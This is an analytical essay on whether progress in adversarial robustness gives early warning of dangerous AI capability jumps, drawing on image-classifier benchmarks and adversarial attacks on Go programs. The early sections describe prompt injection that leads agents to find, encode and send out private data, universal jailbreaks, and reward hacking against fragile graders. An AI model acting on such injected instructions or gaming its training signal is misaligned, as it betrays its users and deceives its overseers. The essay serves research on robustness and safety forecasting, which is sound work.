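# Does progress in adversarial robustness give early warning of dangerous jumps in AI capability?

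## The claim, and what an early-warning measure must do

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an AI system keeps behaving correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail. Image classifiers, game-playing programs and chatbots have all done badly on such inputs, often while doing very well on ordinary ones. Some people expect this weakness to go away at about the time AI systems learn to direct their own learning, because they think both changes require the same missing ability. If they are right, a marked improvement in robustness would give forecasters reason to expect a sharp rise in what AI systems can do, including things that could cause severe harm.

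The claim has no founding text. Parts of it appear in essays, online debates and technical papers that are mostly about something else, and they support at least three versions of the claim.

Forecasters want early warning because the responses are slow. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six abilities that should trigger strong precautions if an AI model acquires them. They include guiding a non-expert through the production and release of a chemical or biological weapon, cyberattack, mass persuasion, and automating AI research. Karnofsky looked for threats with a real chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion. Some of the precautions, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from capable thieves, need long preparation. *Bare Minimum Mitigations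 for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that once AI systems do much of the work of developing AI, dangerous abilities may improve so quickly that governments recognise the threat too late to defend against it.

One of Karnofsky's precautions is a kind of robustness, in which a model reliably refuses dangerous requests however the user phrases them. If this robustness comes before dangerous capabilities, it may both warn of the danger and help contain it. Otherwise, models will acquire those capabilities while users can still get past their refusals with the right prompt.

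### What robustness means and how people measure it

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model gets it wrong. An attacker can do this to an image classifier without any code, by writing a word on a label and sticking it to an object. The classifier then identifies the object as whatever the word names. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI shows such an attack on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Other attacks change an image's pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference.

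With language models, the most common worry is now about AI agents, which are models that read web pages and files and use software tools on someone's behalf. In an attack called *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them as if they came from its user. The newsletter Import AI (2026) lists possible aims of attackers, such as getting the agent to find private data, encode it and send it out. Attackers can also use the tools themselves. A tool described as "submit SQL query" (a request to a database) might copy out the whole database, and according to *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), a model can check the form of such a description but not what the tool does.

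In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and finds an input that gets the model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A *universal* jailbreak works across many such requests.

A system's robustness is always relative to an attacker, and a *threat model* states what that attacker may know, what they may change and what resources they may use. For classifiers, the usual score is *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs the model still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. For language models, it is more often the *attack success rate*, which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of cases in which an attack works within a set number of attempts. These two figures can differ enormously. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will work. A system with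 a 1% success rate per attempt may therefore be fairly safe or badly exposed, depending on how many attempts the attacker can make.

It also matters whether the attack is *static*, using a fixed set of hard inputs, or *adaptive*, with the attacker searching for new inputs that defeat the system being tested. Developers can get a system to pass a static test without making it much harder to attack. The standard defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers find attacks that work on the model, label them with the right answers, and train the model on them. They can also put filters and monitoring around the model without changing it. *Model-level* robustness is the trained model's own resistance to attack, while *system-level* robustness is the resistance of the whole product, including any filters and monitoring.

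The other side of the claim concerns *self-directed learning*, in which a system generates much of its own experience, tasks or feedback, with little human labelling. A program that improves by playing against itself is a limited example. A broader form would let a deployed system keep learning from whatever it encounters, and *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) notes that researchers often call this a major missing component of current models. The characteristic failure of self-directed learning is *reward hacking*, where the system scores well on the training or test signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

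The event to forecast is a *dangerous capability jump*, a rise in a harmful ability well above its prior trend. To define "above trend," forecasters need a measure of ability. One option is a *capabilities score*, a single number for a model's general ability, estimated from its results on many benchmarks.

### Three versions of the claim

The *common-difficulty* version holds that robustness and self-directed learning need the same missing ability and so arrive together. One candidate is the ability to pick out the intended rule from the many that fit the training data. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* gives the example of an engineer trying to fool a cat detector, who will quickly find what looks like an ordinary photograph of a cat that the detector gets wrong. The detector may fail partly because many rules fit its training data about equally well, and nothing in the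 training singles out the intended one.

If a system directs its own learning, its actions would constantly lead it into situations that its earlier data did not cover, where rules that agreed on that data give different answers. An attacker produces the same kind of situation on purpose. FAR.AI's essay discusses a similar idea, that perhaps current systems have only a facsimile of intelligence and truly intelligent ones will shed many of these faults. FAR.AI found the idea plausible but was deeply uncertain about it.

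The claim implies that adversarial robustness and dangerous capabilities both stay weak for a long while, then improve at the same time. Its weak point is the assumption that the same ability underlies both. Resisting altered pixels, resisting a persuasive liar and resisting a mistake in one's own reasoning may be separate skills that arrive years apart, in which case there is no single robustness to watch.

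In the *bottleneck* version, self-directed learning cannot go far until robustness is solved. A system that teaches itself needs something to grade its attempts, and if the grader is another trained model, it has adversarial examples of its own. Training pushes the learner towards whatever scores well, including those examples. FAR.AI makes this point about any arrangement in which one model supplies the training signal for another, and gives it as the reason reward hacking is so common. If the grader is fragile, the learner's scores keep rising after it has stopped improving at the task. Robustness must therefore come first, and self-directed learning follows after an interval that the argument leaves unspecified.

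This is the easiest version to refute, because one system that taught itself to a very high level and stayed easy to defeat would be enough. Go programs appear to be such a system, since they became superhuman through self-play and still lose to simple tricks. A defender can reply that the rules of Go provide an exact grader, which most real tasks lack. That reply still defends the argument, but only for tasks without an exact grader. Even in those tasks, people can keep correcting the grader during training, and how much human feedback that takes is disputed.

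A more general objection comes from *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, an online debate between Abram and Tsvi about how soon very powerful AI will arrive. Abram draws on the *AI 2027* forecast to argue that language models need not improve at everything. If they keep improving at the abilities that speed up AI research, the lagging ones can catch up later. Failed attempts at capability research set researchers back little, so they can keep fixing one shortcoming after another. Tsvi thinks the models lack a deeper ability, which is to originate ideas instead of copying them. The debate was not about robustness, but Abram's point applies to it. If a fragile system can do useful AI research, its fragility does not prevent progress toward very powerful AI.

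The *by-product* version claims the least for robustness. It holds that general capability brings robustness with it, so robustness merely reflects how capable a system already is. According to FAR.AI, people who work on AI safety have often assumed something like this. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment* rejects the belief that "more capable models won't be fooled like this". Still, FAR.AI grants that training on large general datasets makes image classifiers more robust, and that raising general capability may be one of the easiest ways to get a more robust model. On this version, robustness rises alongside capability or a little behind it, and a robustness test measures capability indirectly.

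### The rival expectation: robustness lags

FAR.AI concluded in a March 2023 essay that worst-case robustness might continue to lag average-case ability, even in very advanced systems. Average-case ability is performance on typical inputs, while worst-case robustness is performance on the inputs an attacker would pick. Nearly a decade of research on defending image classifiers had produced modest results, and the defended classifiers were less accurate on ordinary pictures, a loss called the "robustness tax". Language models also remained exploitable after a good deal of adversarial training.

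FAR.AI also put the chance that someone would solve robustness before transformative AI (roughly, AI that remakes the economy) at 20%, after it at 45%, and never at 35%. "Solved" was a low bar, meaning only that nobody could practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. These were one group's subjective guesses, and much has happened since, but they imply odds of four to one against a solution arriving early enough to give warning. The odds of a useful warning may be slightly better, since partial progress might give some warning even if a full solution comes late.

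The reasoning behind the 45% reverses the claim, because it has capability causing robustness. Once AI systems can do research, they can do robustness research, and once much of the economy depends on them, companies and governments will pay for it. The two would correlate strongly over several decades, but this wouldn't support the claim, because robustness would have improved after capability, too late to give a warning.

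FAR.AI proposed comparing the slopes of robustness and capability, meaning how fast each improves as models and datasets grow. The gap between them widens if robustness has the shallower slope and closes if it has the steeper one. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* describes measurements of this kind that FAR.AI later took on language models. But slopes alone can't show whether progress in robustness gives early warning of jumps in capability. Robustness could improve slowly and still give warning if a small improvement reliably came a year before each jump, or improve quickly and give no warning because the improvements always came too late.

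### Four tests for a leading indicator

To be a leading indicator of dangerous jumps in AI capability, a measure of adversarial robustness must change before the jumps occur, improve on forecasts based on current capability alone, and give few false alarms. There must also be an understandable reason why robustness and the jumps are connected.

An early-warning measure must change before the dangerous ability appears, which is hard to ensure. AI companies already rely on a version of this idea when they test for "precursor" abilities that should appear before dangerous ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that this assumes precursors exist, that evaluators can measure them, and that evaluators will catch them in time. The gap between precursor and danger may be shorter than the interval between tests. Or a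 third factor may produce both at once, leaving no warning period. The common-difficulty version describes such a factor. It ties robustness more closely to self-directed learning than the by-product version does, but in its strict form it gives forecasters no warning. Only the bottleneck version implies a lead, and that lead must be longer than the time needed to respond.

A regression can express the requirement that robustness add information:

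C(t+k) = a + b·C(t) + c·R(t) + error

C is capability, R is robustness, t is the date of the forecast, and k is how far ahead it looks, say twelve months. The term b·C(t) covers what present capability implies about future capability, a is a constant, and c measures what robustness adds once capability is known. Robustness is a useful indicator only if c is reliably different from zero. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 100 and c is 0.2. If two models are equally capable today but one is 20 points more robust, its forecast capability score a year ahead is 4 points higher. If c is zero, both models get the same forecast.

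The bottleneck version implies a positive c, at least once robustness passes the level the bottleneck requires. The by-product version implies a c of about zero even if R and C rise closely together, so a chart showing both rising doesn't prove that robustness gives early warning. If robustness lags capability, the equation has to be reversed, with past capability predicting later robustness.

c is hard to estimate for the same reason. When R and C have a correlation of 0.95, the uncertainty around c is about 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, and there are few generations of AI models to estimate it from. Noise can also make c misleading. If the capability score is a rough measurement, a robustness test can have a positive c just because it is a second rough measurement of the same thing, as a second thermometer improves a temperature reading. That would help a forecaster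 somewhat, but it would not be evidence that robustness unlocks anything.

Because jumps are rare, even an indicator that catches most of them can give mostly false alarms. If 200 quarters contained 10 jumps, an indicator that fired before 8 of them and in only a tenth of the 190 ordinary quarters would give 27 alarms, 19 of them false. Karnofsky's precautions may include delaying a model's release, so people would soon ignore an indicator that was usually wrong.

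Robustness could well rise for reasons unrelated to AI capability. A company might add a filter to its product, which improves system-level robustness without changing the model. Defenders might also find a method that works. FAR.AI recalls that codebreakers beat cipher after cipher for decades. The encryption standard that the United States introduced in 1975 was broken in 1999, but better cryptography has kept its 2001 successor secure. An equivalent advance in AI defences would be little evidence about self-directed learning.

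An early-warning measure needs a reason for its link to capability jumps, even if the statistics hold up, mostly because there are so many things one could measure and so few jumps to check them against. Anyone who tries twenty unrelated measures at the usual 5% significance level should expect one to pass by luck. A forecaster who knows the mechanism also knows what to measure. If fragile graders are what hold back self-directed learning, the forecaster should track the robustness of graders, since the accuracy of image classifiers under attack is at best loosely related to it.

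### Why jumps are hard to foresee

An AI system can gain an ability suddenly even when the skills behind it improve steadily. Suppose a task has 20 steps and any mistake makes the whole task fail. If the system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it finishes the task with probability p^20. Raising its reliability per step from 90% to 99% therefore raises its chance of finishing from 12% to 82%. The effect is stronger for a task of 100 steps.

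| Reliability per step | Success on a 20-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 97% | 54% | 5% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Suppose per-step reliability rises by one point a quarter. On the 20-step task, going from 90% to 91% raises the success rate by 3 points, while going from 98% to 99% raises it by 15. On the 100-step task, an evaluator who made 50 attempts with a system that is 95% reliable per step would see no successes about three times in four. The evaluator would then report that the system cannot do the task, and that conclusion would be wrong a few quarters later.

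Real tasks are easier in one respect, since a system that notices its mistakes can repair them. This ability can also improve gradually but show up abruptly in the results. Some jumps require no change in the model. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws of one type. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

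The choice of C can therefore decide the result of the regression. If C is the success rate on a long task, it stays near zero for years, and almost any steadily rising series, including robustness, will seem to have predicted the jump. Reliability per step would also have predicted it, with less effort, and the reason for the link is obvious. A fair test therefore compares robustness with the best available measure of the underlying ability, on a scale where steady progress looks steady. In the 20-step example, the logarithm of the success rate works because it is 20 times the logarithm of p.

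## Image classifiers: the benchmark that lagged while capabilities leapt

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Three of the benchmarks measured ability, using problems from high-school mathematics contests (MATH), multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and video recognition. The fourth measured robustness, testing how many tiny photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection an image classifier could still identify after an attacker had altered them.

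| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. The MATH and MMLU results were above the forecasters' 90% ranges. The contest's design probably doesn't fully explain these underestimates. Its prizes came to about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty people could express. But Steinhardt also paid a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without those limits, and it was too low as well. AI's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

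Google's Minerva model raised the record on MATH from 7% to 50% in one step. Google released the result on the day the forecasts closed. If it had done so a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly optimistic. The size of the forecasters' error was therefore partly luck, but the jump was real, and an early-warning measure should signal such jumps in advance.

A year later, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The original forecast for MATH in 2025 was 52%. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence puts expert level on MMLU at 89.8%, so GPT-4's 86.4% was already close. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that its R1 model solved 97.3% of a widely used subset of MATH.

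Steinhardt's 2023 review covered only MATH and MMLU, but a public leaderboard called RobustBench tracks robustness. In an old copy of the leaderboard, which Carlini used as a test question for language models, the two best results from 2023 are 71.07% and 70.69%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) then reached 73.71%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 models on this part of the leaderboard in July 2026, none of them published after 2024, with a top score of 75.28%.

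Sources disagree about which model holds the record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still places Bartoldson's model first. RobustBench records both a score under its standard attack and the lowest score known under any attack, which may explain the disagreement. Either way, robust accuracy has risen by 7 to 9 points since June 2022.

### How the benchmark and the main defence work

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each pixel in a 32-by-32 grid. It shows one of ten kinds of object, such as a frog, a ship or a truck. The attacker may change each number by at most 8/255 of its full range, so on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. People usually still see the same object after these changes.

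RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a package of four attacks, on each test image, and the classifier gets credit only if it classifies the image correctly under all four. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested an ordinary classifier that identified 94.78% of unaltered images and 0% of attacked ones. They also point out that the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack might succeed where AutoAttack fails. Nobody can check every permitted change. Even if the attacker could only raise or lower each of an image's 3,072 numbers by the maximum amount allowed, there would be 2^3072 combinations, a number with 925 digits.

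Nearly all the leading defences use adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it in 2017. They wrote the problem as a contest between an attacker and a defender:

min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

f_θ is the classifier and θ its weights. δ is the attacker's change to the image, with each entry between −8/255 and 8/255. L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most damaging change to each image, and the outer part is the defender's search for weights that keep the damage low on average.

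In one training step on a picture of a frog, the computer first adds a small random change to each of the picture's 3,072 numbers, which might turn a red value of 100 into 103. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each number would increase the loss, and moves the number by 2 in that direction. Over several rounds, the red value goes to 105, then 107, then 108, where the limit stops it. If lowering the value would increase the loss in a later round, it drops back to 106. After ten rounds the picture still looks like a frog to a person, but the classifier may well call it a bird. The computer then adjusts the weights so that the classifier gives "frog" a higher probability on the altered picture. It creates a new attack for the next picture, aimed at the slightly changed classifier.

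Bartoldson and colleagues used this ten-round recipe and estimated that each training step takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

### Why progress was slow

Robustness lagged partly because of cost and partly because it is a harder task. An ordinary classifier has to get individual pictures right, whereas a robust one also has to get right all the possible pictures close to each of them. This makes the boundary between the classes more complicated, and *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, explains that learning such a boundary usually takes a larger model.

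The classifier also has to stop using some cues that work. The essay describes an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a model only on adversarial examples with the "wrong" labels, such as pictures of birds altered to register as bicycles and labelled "bicycle". The model did well on unaltered pictures. The faint patterns in the alterations must therefore carry real information about bicycles, even though people cannot see them. A robust classifier has to ignore such patterns because an attacker can easily fake them, which helps to explain the robustness tax. Bunzel found that the CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench were, on average, 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than undefended models of the same or similar design.

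Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust learning can also need far more data. They analysed an artificial problem with two classes, where each example is a list of d numbers made by adding random noise to the centre of its class. At the noise level they chose, one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs. But if an attacker can shift every number by up to ε, the number of examples that any learning method needs grows roughly as ε²√d. For a fixed ε, quadrupling d about doubles the number of examples needed.

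The proof assumes this particular kind of data. In a second artificial problem, where the numbers take only two values, Schmidt and colleagues found that a simple rounding step removes most of the need for extra data. So the theorem shows that robust learning can require far more data than ordinary learning, but not how much more it requires for photographs. The theorem fits what happened on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images. Researchers made progress by adding synthetic images, and Bartoldson's best model trained on 500 million samples, about seven in eight of them synthetic.

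A model with roughly n parameters can memorise n training examples. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a "law of robustness", which says that fitting those examples *smoothly*, so that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the output, takes roughly n × d parameters, where d is the number of values in each input. With p parameters, the steepest slope of the fitted function must be at least about √(nd/p). For CIFAR-10's original training set, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. Ignoring constants that the theorem does not specify, a model with a hundredth as many parameters would have to be at least ten times as steep somewhere.

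This result also assumes that the labels contain some randomness, that the model fits them closely enough to capture some of that randomness, that the inputs are spread out in a certain technical sense, and that no parameter is enormous. Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, which probably lowers the required model size. Under the theorem, size is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, so a huge model can still be fragile.

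Bartoldson and colleagues measured what the two theorems leave open. They trained classifiers of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities, 233 combinations of model and data in all, and fitted formulas to the results. If the synthetic images were as good as real ones, one of the formulas would reduce to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and L is the loss, which in this case mixes performance on attacked and unaltered images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. E stays however large they get. The fits suggested that earlier researchers had used models that were too big for their datasets, and a model with 79 million parameters duly beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million.

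The longer-range predictions were less encouraging. Robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and matching people would take about 10^30 calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. The paper's best model had used a little over 10^21, nearly a billion times fewer. These figures extrapolate far beyond data from one family of classifiers and one training method, and a better method could make them irrelevant.

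Much of the plateau at 90% may be due to a flaw in the test rather than a failure of the classifiers. Three members of Bartoldson's team, along with GPT-4, looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model. The people identified about 64% of them correctly on average. Assuming they would also have identified every image the model got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. In 727 of the images, the attack seemed to have left no clear object or made the picture look like something else. The study does not measure how robust human vision is, because only three team members took part and the attacks targeted the model rather than them.

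Because some of the images are spoiled, the sensible target is around 90%, not 100%. Accounting for them barely changes how far the model is from that target. With the spoiled images removed, the model scores 79.49% and people score 96.46%, a gap of 17 points, the same as before.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts an older disagreement that these findings bear on. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would work given a big enough model and enough data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, expected the usual training methods to leave odd failures that no feasible amount of computing power would remove. Bartoldson's curves support Christiano's guess in principle, since robustness keeps improving with scale until it reaches roughly human performance. But getting there would take a billion times more compute, so Yudkowsky's prediction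 is more useful for planning a budget.

### A jump without a warning

The contest gives fairly clear evidence against the idea that robustness leads capability. In June 2022 robust accuracy was lower than forecasters had expected. Anyone who used it to judge the pace of AI would have concluded that progress was a bit slow, even though the MATH record rose by 43 points that same day. Robust accuracy gave no warning of the big rise on MMLU either. The robustness record rose by about 4 points in the following year and a few more the year after, which looks like steady progress on a hard problem.

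Any influence seems to have run from capability to robustness. AI first became good at making pictures, and researchers then used the pictures to make classifiers harder to fool. The synthetic training images came from diffusion models, the technology behind many AI image generators, and one of the two leading entries of 2023 is titled "Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training". Bartoldson and colleagues also found that better synthetic images gave more robust classifiers.

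This single comparison is limited evidence. MATH and MMLU both improved because language models improved, so their gains are closer to one jump than two, and neither benchmark measures a dangerous ability. The flat robustness record since 2024 is also ambiguous, because researchers may have lost interest in CIFAR-10. The robustness scores come from small image classifiers and the jumps from large language models, so the comparison tests only whether robustness in one part of AI gives warning about another. It does not test how language models' own robustness changes with size.

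A better objection from defenders of the original claim is that these were the wrong kind of jumps. Minerva and GPT-4 learned mostly from text that people had written. If robustness arrives together with *self-directed* learning, there was no reason to expect it to improve in 2022. This is fair, but it concedes that AI can make very large gains without any improvement in robustness. The objection is also harder to apply to R1, which DeepSeek trained largely by letting it attempt problems and rewarding answers that a program could check. That is at least a step towards self-directed learning, yet the CIFAR-10 robustness record did not improve.

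### Is the pixel problem too narrow?

Another reply is that CIFAR-10 was the wrong benchmark to watch. Its threat model allows one kind of attack, a small change to each pixel, and real attackers have many others. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* lists several, including rotating the image, sticking a patch on it, and searching through real photographs for one that the classifier gets wrong. It also cites evidence that defending against one type of attack can leave a classifier more exposed to another. A high score on RobustBench might therefore show only that a classifier resists small pixel changes.

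Adversarial training also depends on the task being narrow. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* observes that it needs a description of what the attacker may do and a correct label for every attacked input. Both are easy to provide for images, because a slightly altered picture of a frog is still a picture of a frog. A system that learns from whatever it meets in the world has no list of possible surprises and no one to label them. On this view, neither success nor slow progress on CIFAR-10 would tell us much about general learning.

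Stanislav Fort, an AI researcher who works on adversarial attacks, takes nearly the opposite position. Fort sees the vision problem as a small version of the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. People know what a tortoise looks like but cannot write the rule down, so they give the machine examples, and it learns a rule that matches theirs almost everywhere. The exceptions are so rare that random testing will almost never find one, but so many exist that an attacker can find one near almost any picture. Fort expects the same of AI systems that learn human values from examples. In Fort's view, adversarial training fixes the exceptions one at a time and can never fix them all.

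Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli tried to measure the mismatch. Starting from random noise, they generated images that the classifier assigned to a given class with more than 90% confidence, and estimated in how many independent directions those images varied. They did this for each class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with between 10 and 20 for real photographs of the same class. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to every point, so every picture of a dog is close to an image that the classifier would call a cat. In a simplified model, the average squared distance from a random image to such a set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the number of directions rose to the maximum.

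The problem extended beyond small classifiers to CLIP, a general image-and-text model, which gave more than 135,000 directions out of 150,528. A prompt of random letters gave about the same result as "a photo of a bedroom". Across 18 networks, those with fewer directions were more robust, as the theory predicts, but even the most robust were far from the figure for photographs. Comparing networks with photographs probably exaggerates the difference between machines and people. People would also recognise a cat in a cartoon or through static, so the set of images they would call a cat is much larger than the set of cat photographs.

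Human vision looks much more robust than a classifier's, but it isn't immune to attack. This is evidence against a strong form of the view, which Fort also holds, that human vision has no equivalent weakness. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo altered images to attack adversarially trained classifiers, and the alterations also changed what people saw when they looked for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same size had no effect. The alterations were large by the standards of this field, up to about two and a half times the most that a limit of 8/255 would allow on images of that size.

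Progress in robustness is hard to judge, as Fort's own attempt at a solution shows. In 2024 Fort and a colleague built a classifier that combines views of an image at several resolutions, and reported near-record robustness with at most a hundredth of the computation. Zhang and colleagues then removed most of that robustness with an attack designed specifically for the classifier. A forecaster who had taken the first result as a warning of a capability jump would have raised a false alarm.

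If Fort is right that the pixel problem represents the general one, the contest is stronger evidence against robustness as an early warning, because language models went from failing at competition mathematics to solving most of it while a representative sample of the general problem stayed unsolved. If Fort is wrong and pixels are a side issue, the contest is little evidence about the claim, but RobustBench is also no use as an indicator. The claim's defenders would need a case where a system directed its own learning and robustness was central to the task it was learning.

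## Go programs: superhuman through self-play, and still beatable by simple tricks

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The best Go programs learned mainly by playing against themselves, so they were learning to withstand an opponent trying to beat them. If robustness and self-directed learning need the same missing ability, these programs should have both.

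Most of the research uses KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, but with a two-stone head start.

### How self-play works

KataGo's neural network takes in a board position and produces a *policy*, which gives each possible next move a probability, and a *value*, which estimates the chance of winning. Both are guesswork at the start of training.

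To choose a move, the program runs a tree search. It follows a line of moves and replies until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, gets the network's evaluation and adds the position to the tree. Each pass is called a visit. Wherever the line branches, the program takes the move with the highest

V + α · P · √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

V is the average value of the positions examined after that move, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of those positions, N is the number examined from the branching point onwards, and α is a constant. For the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side. Suppose α is 1 and N is 101. Move A has V = 0.55, P = 0.6 and n = 80, so it scores 0.62. Move B has V = 0.50, P = 0.1 and n = 5, so it scores 0.67. The program explores B next because it has examined so few positions after it.

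When the program has used up its visits, it usually plays the move it examined most. It plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to bring its policy closer to the search's choices and its value closer to the actual result. A better network improves the search, which produces better training data, and the cycle repeats. By mid-2022 KataGo had played about 57 million training games, which took the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one V100, a graphics processor used for AI. Its developers designed some of the network's inputs by hand, but nobody labelled positions as good or bad.

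### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It learned much as KataGo had, except that it always played a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network but not read the weights. An adversary that loses every game learns little, so the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo and brought in stronger ones as it began to win. Later they also gradually increased KataGo's search.

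The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the trick failed in all 1,000 test games. But a new adversary, trained against the patched program, found a better trick.

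The new adversary places a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring. Then it surrounds the ring and captures it. A human player would see the danger and capture the small group inside first. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The trick also works on KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
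|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware. They also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had gone wrong with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five. Training the adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and a version trained with about half that compute was nearly as effective.

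The adversary is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and it had a beginner's ranking after more than 2,300 games on a public server. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats the novice.

People can copy the trick. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server, without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat practically anyone. The trick has also worked for other players against at least four other Go programs.

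### Three attempts at a defence

It was reasonable to expect a fix because Go programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and novices can learn to avoid the ring trick in a few minutes. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had started one of them in December 2022. He had KataGo begin 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring trick was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 of its games against a new network that used only a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits. A forecaster who kept testing with the original attack, without retraining it, would have concluded that the weakness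 was almost completely fixed within five months.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network processed the board in small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might make large rings hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players when given plenty of search.

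All three defended programs lost to adversaries trained against them:

| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Adversary's compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds, last adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
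| After nine rounds, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute figure for the transformer is misleading because it includes the compute used to train the original adversary, which Tseng and colleagues adapted to attack the transformer, and because the transformer had little training. The adaptation alone took less compute than training the transformer had.

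All but one of these adversaries used some form of the ring trick. The exception, which won 91% of its games, got KataGo to give away two stones that it seemed set to win back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position then forbade the recapture.

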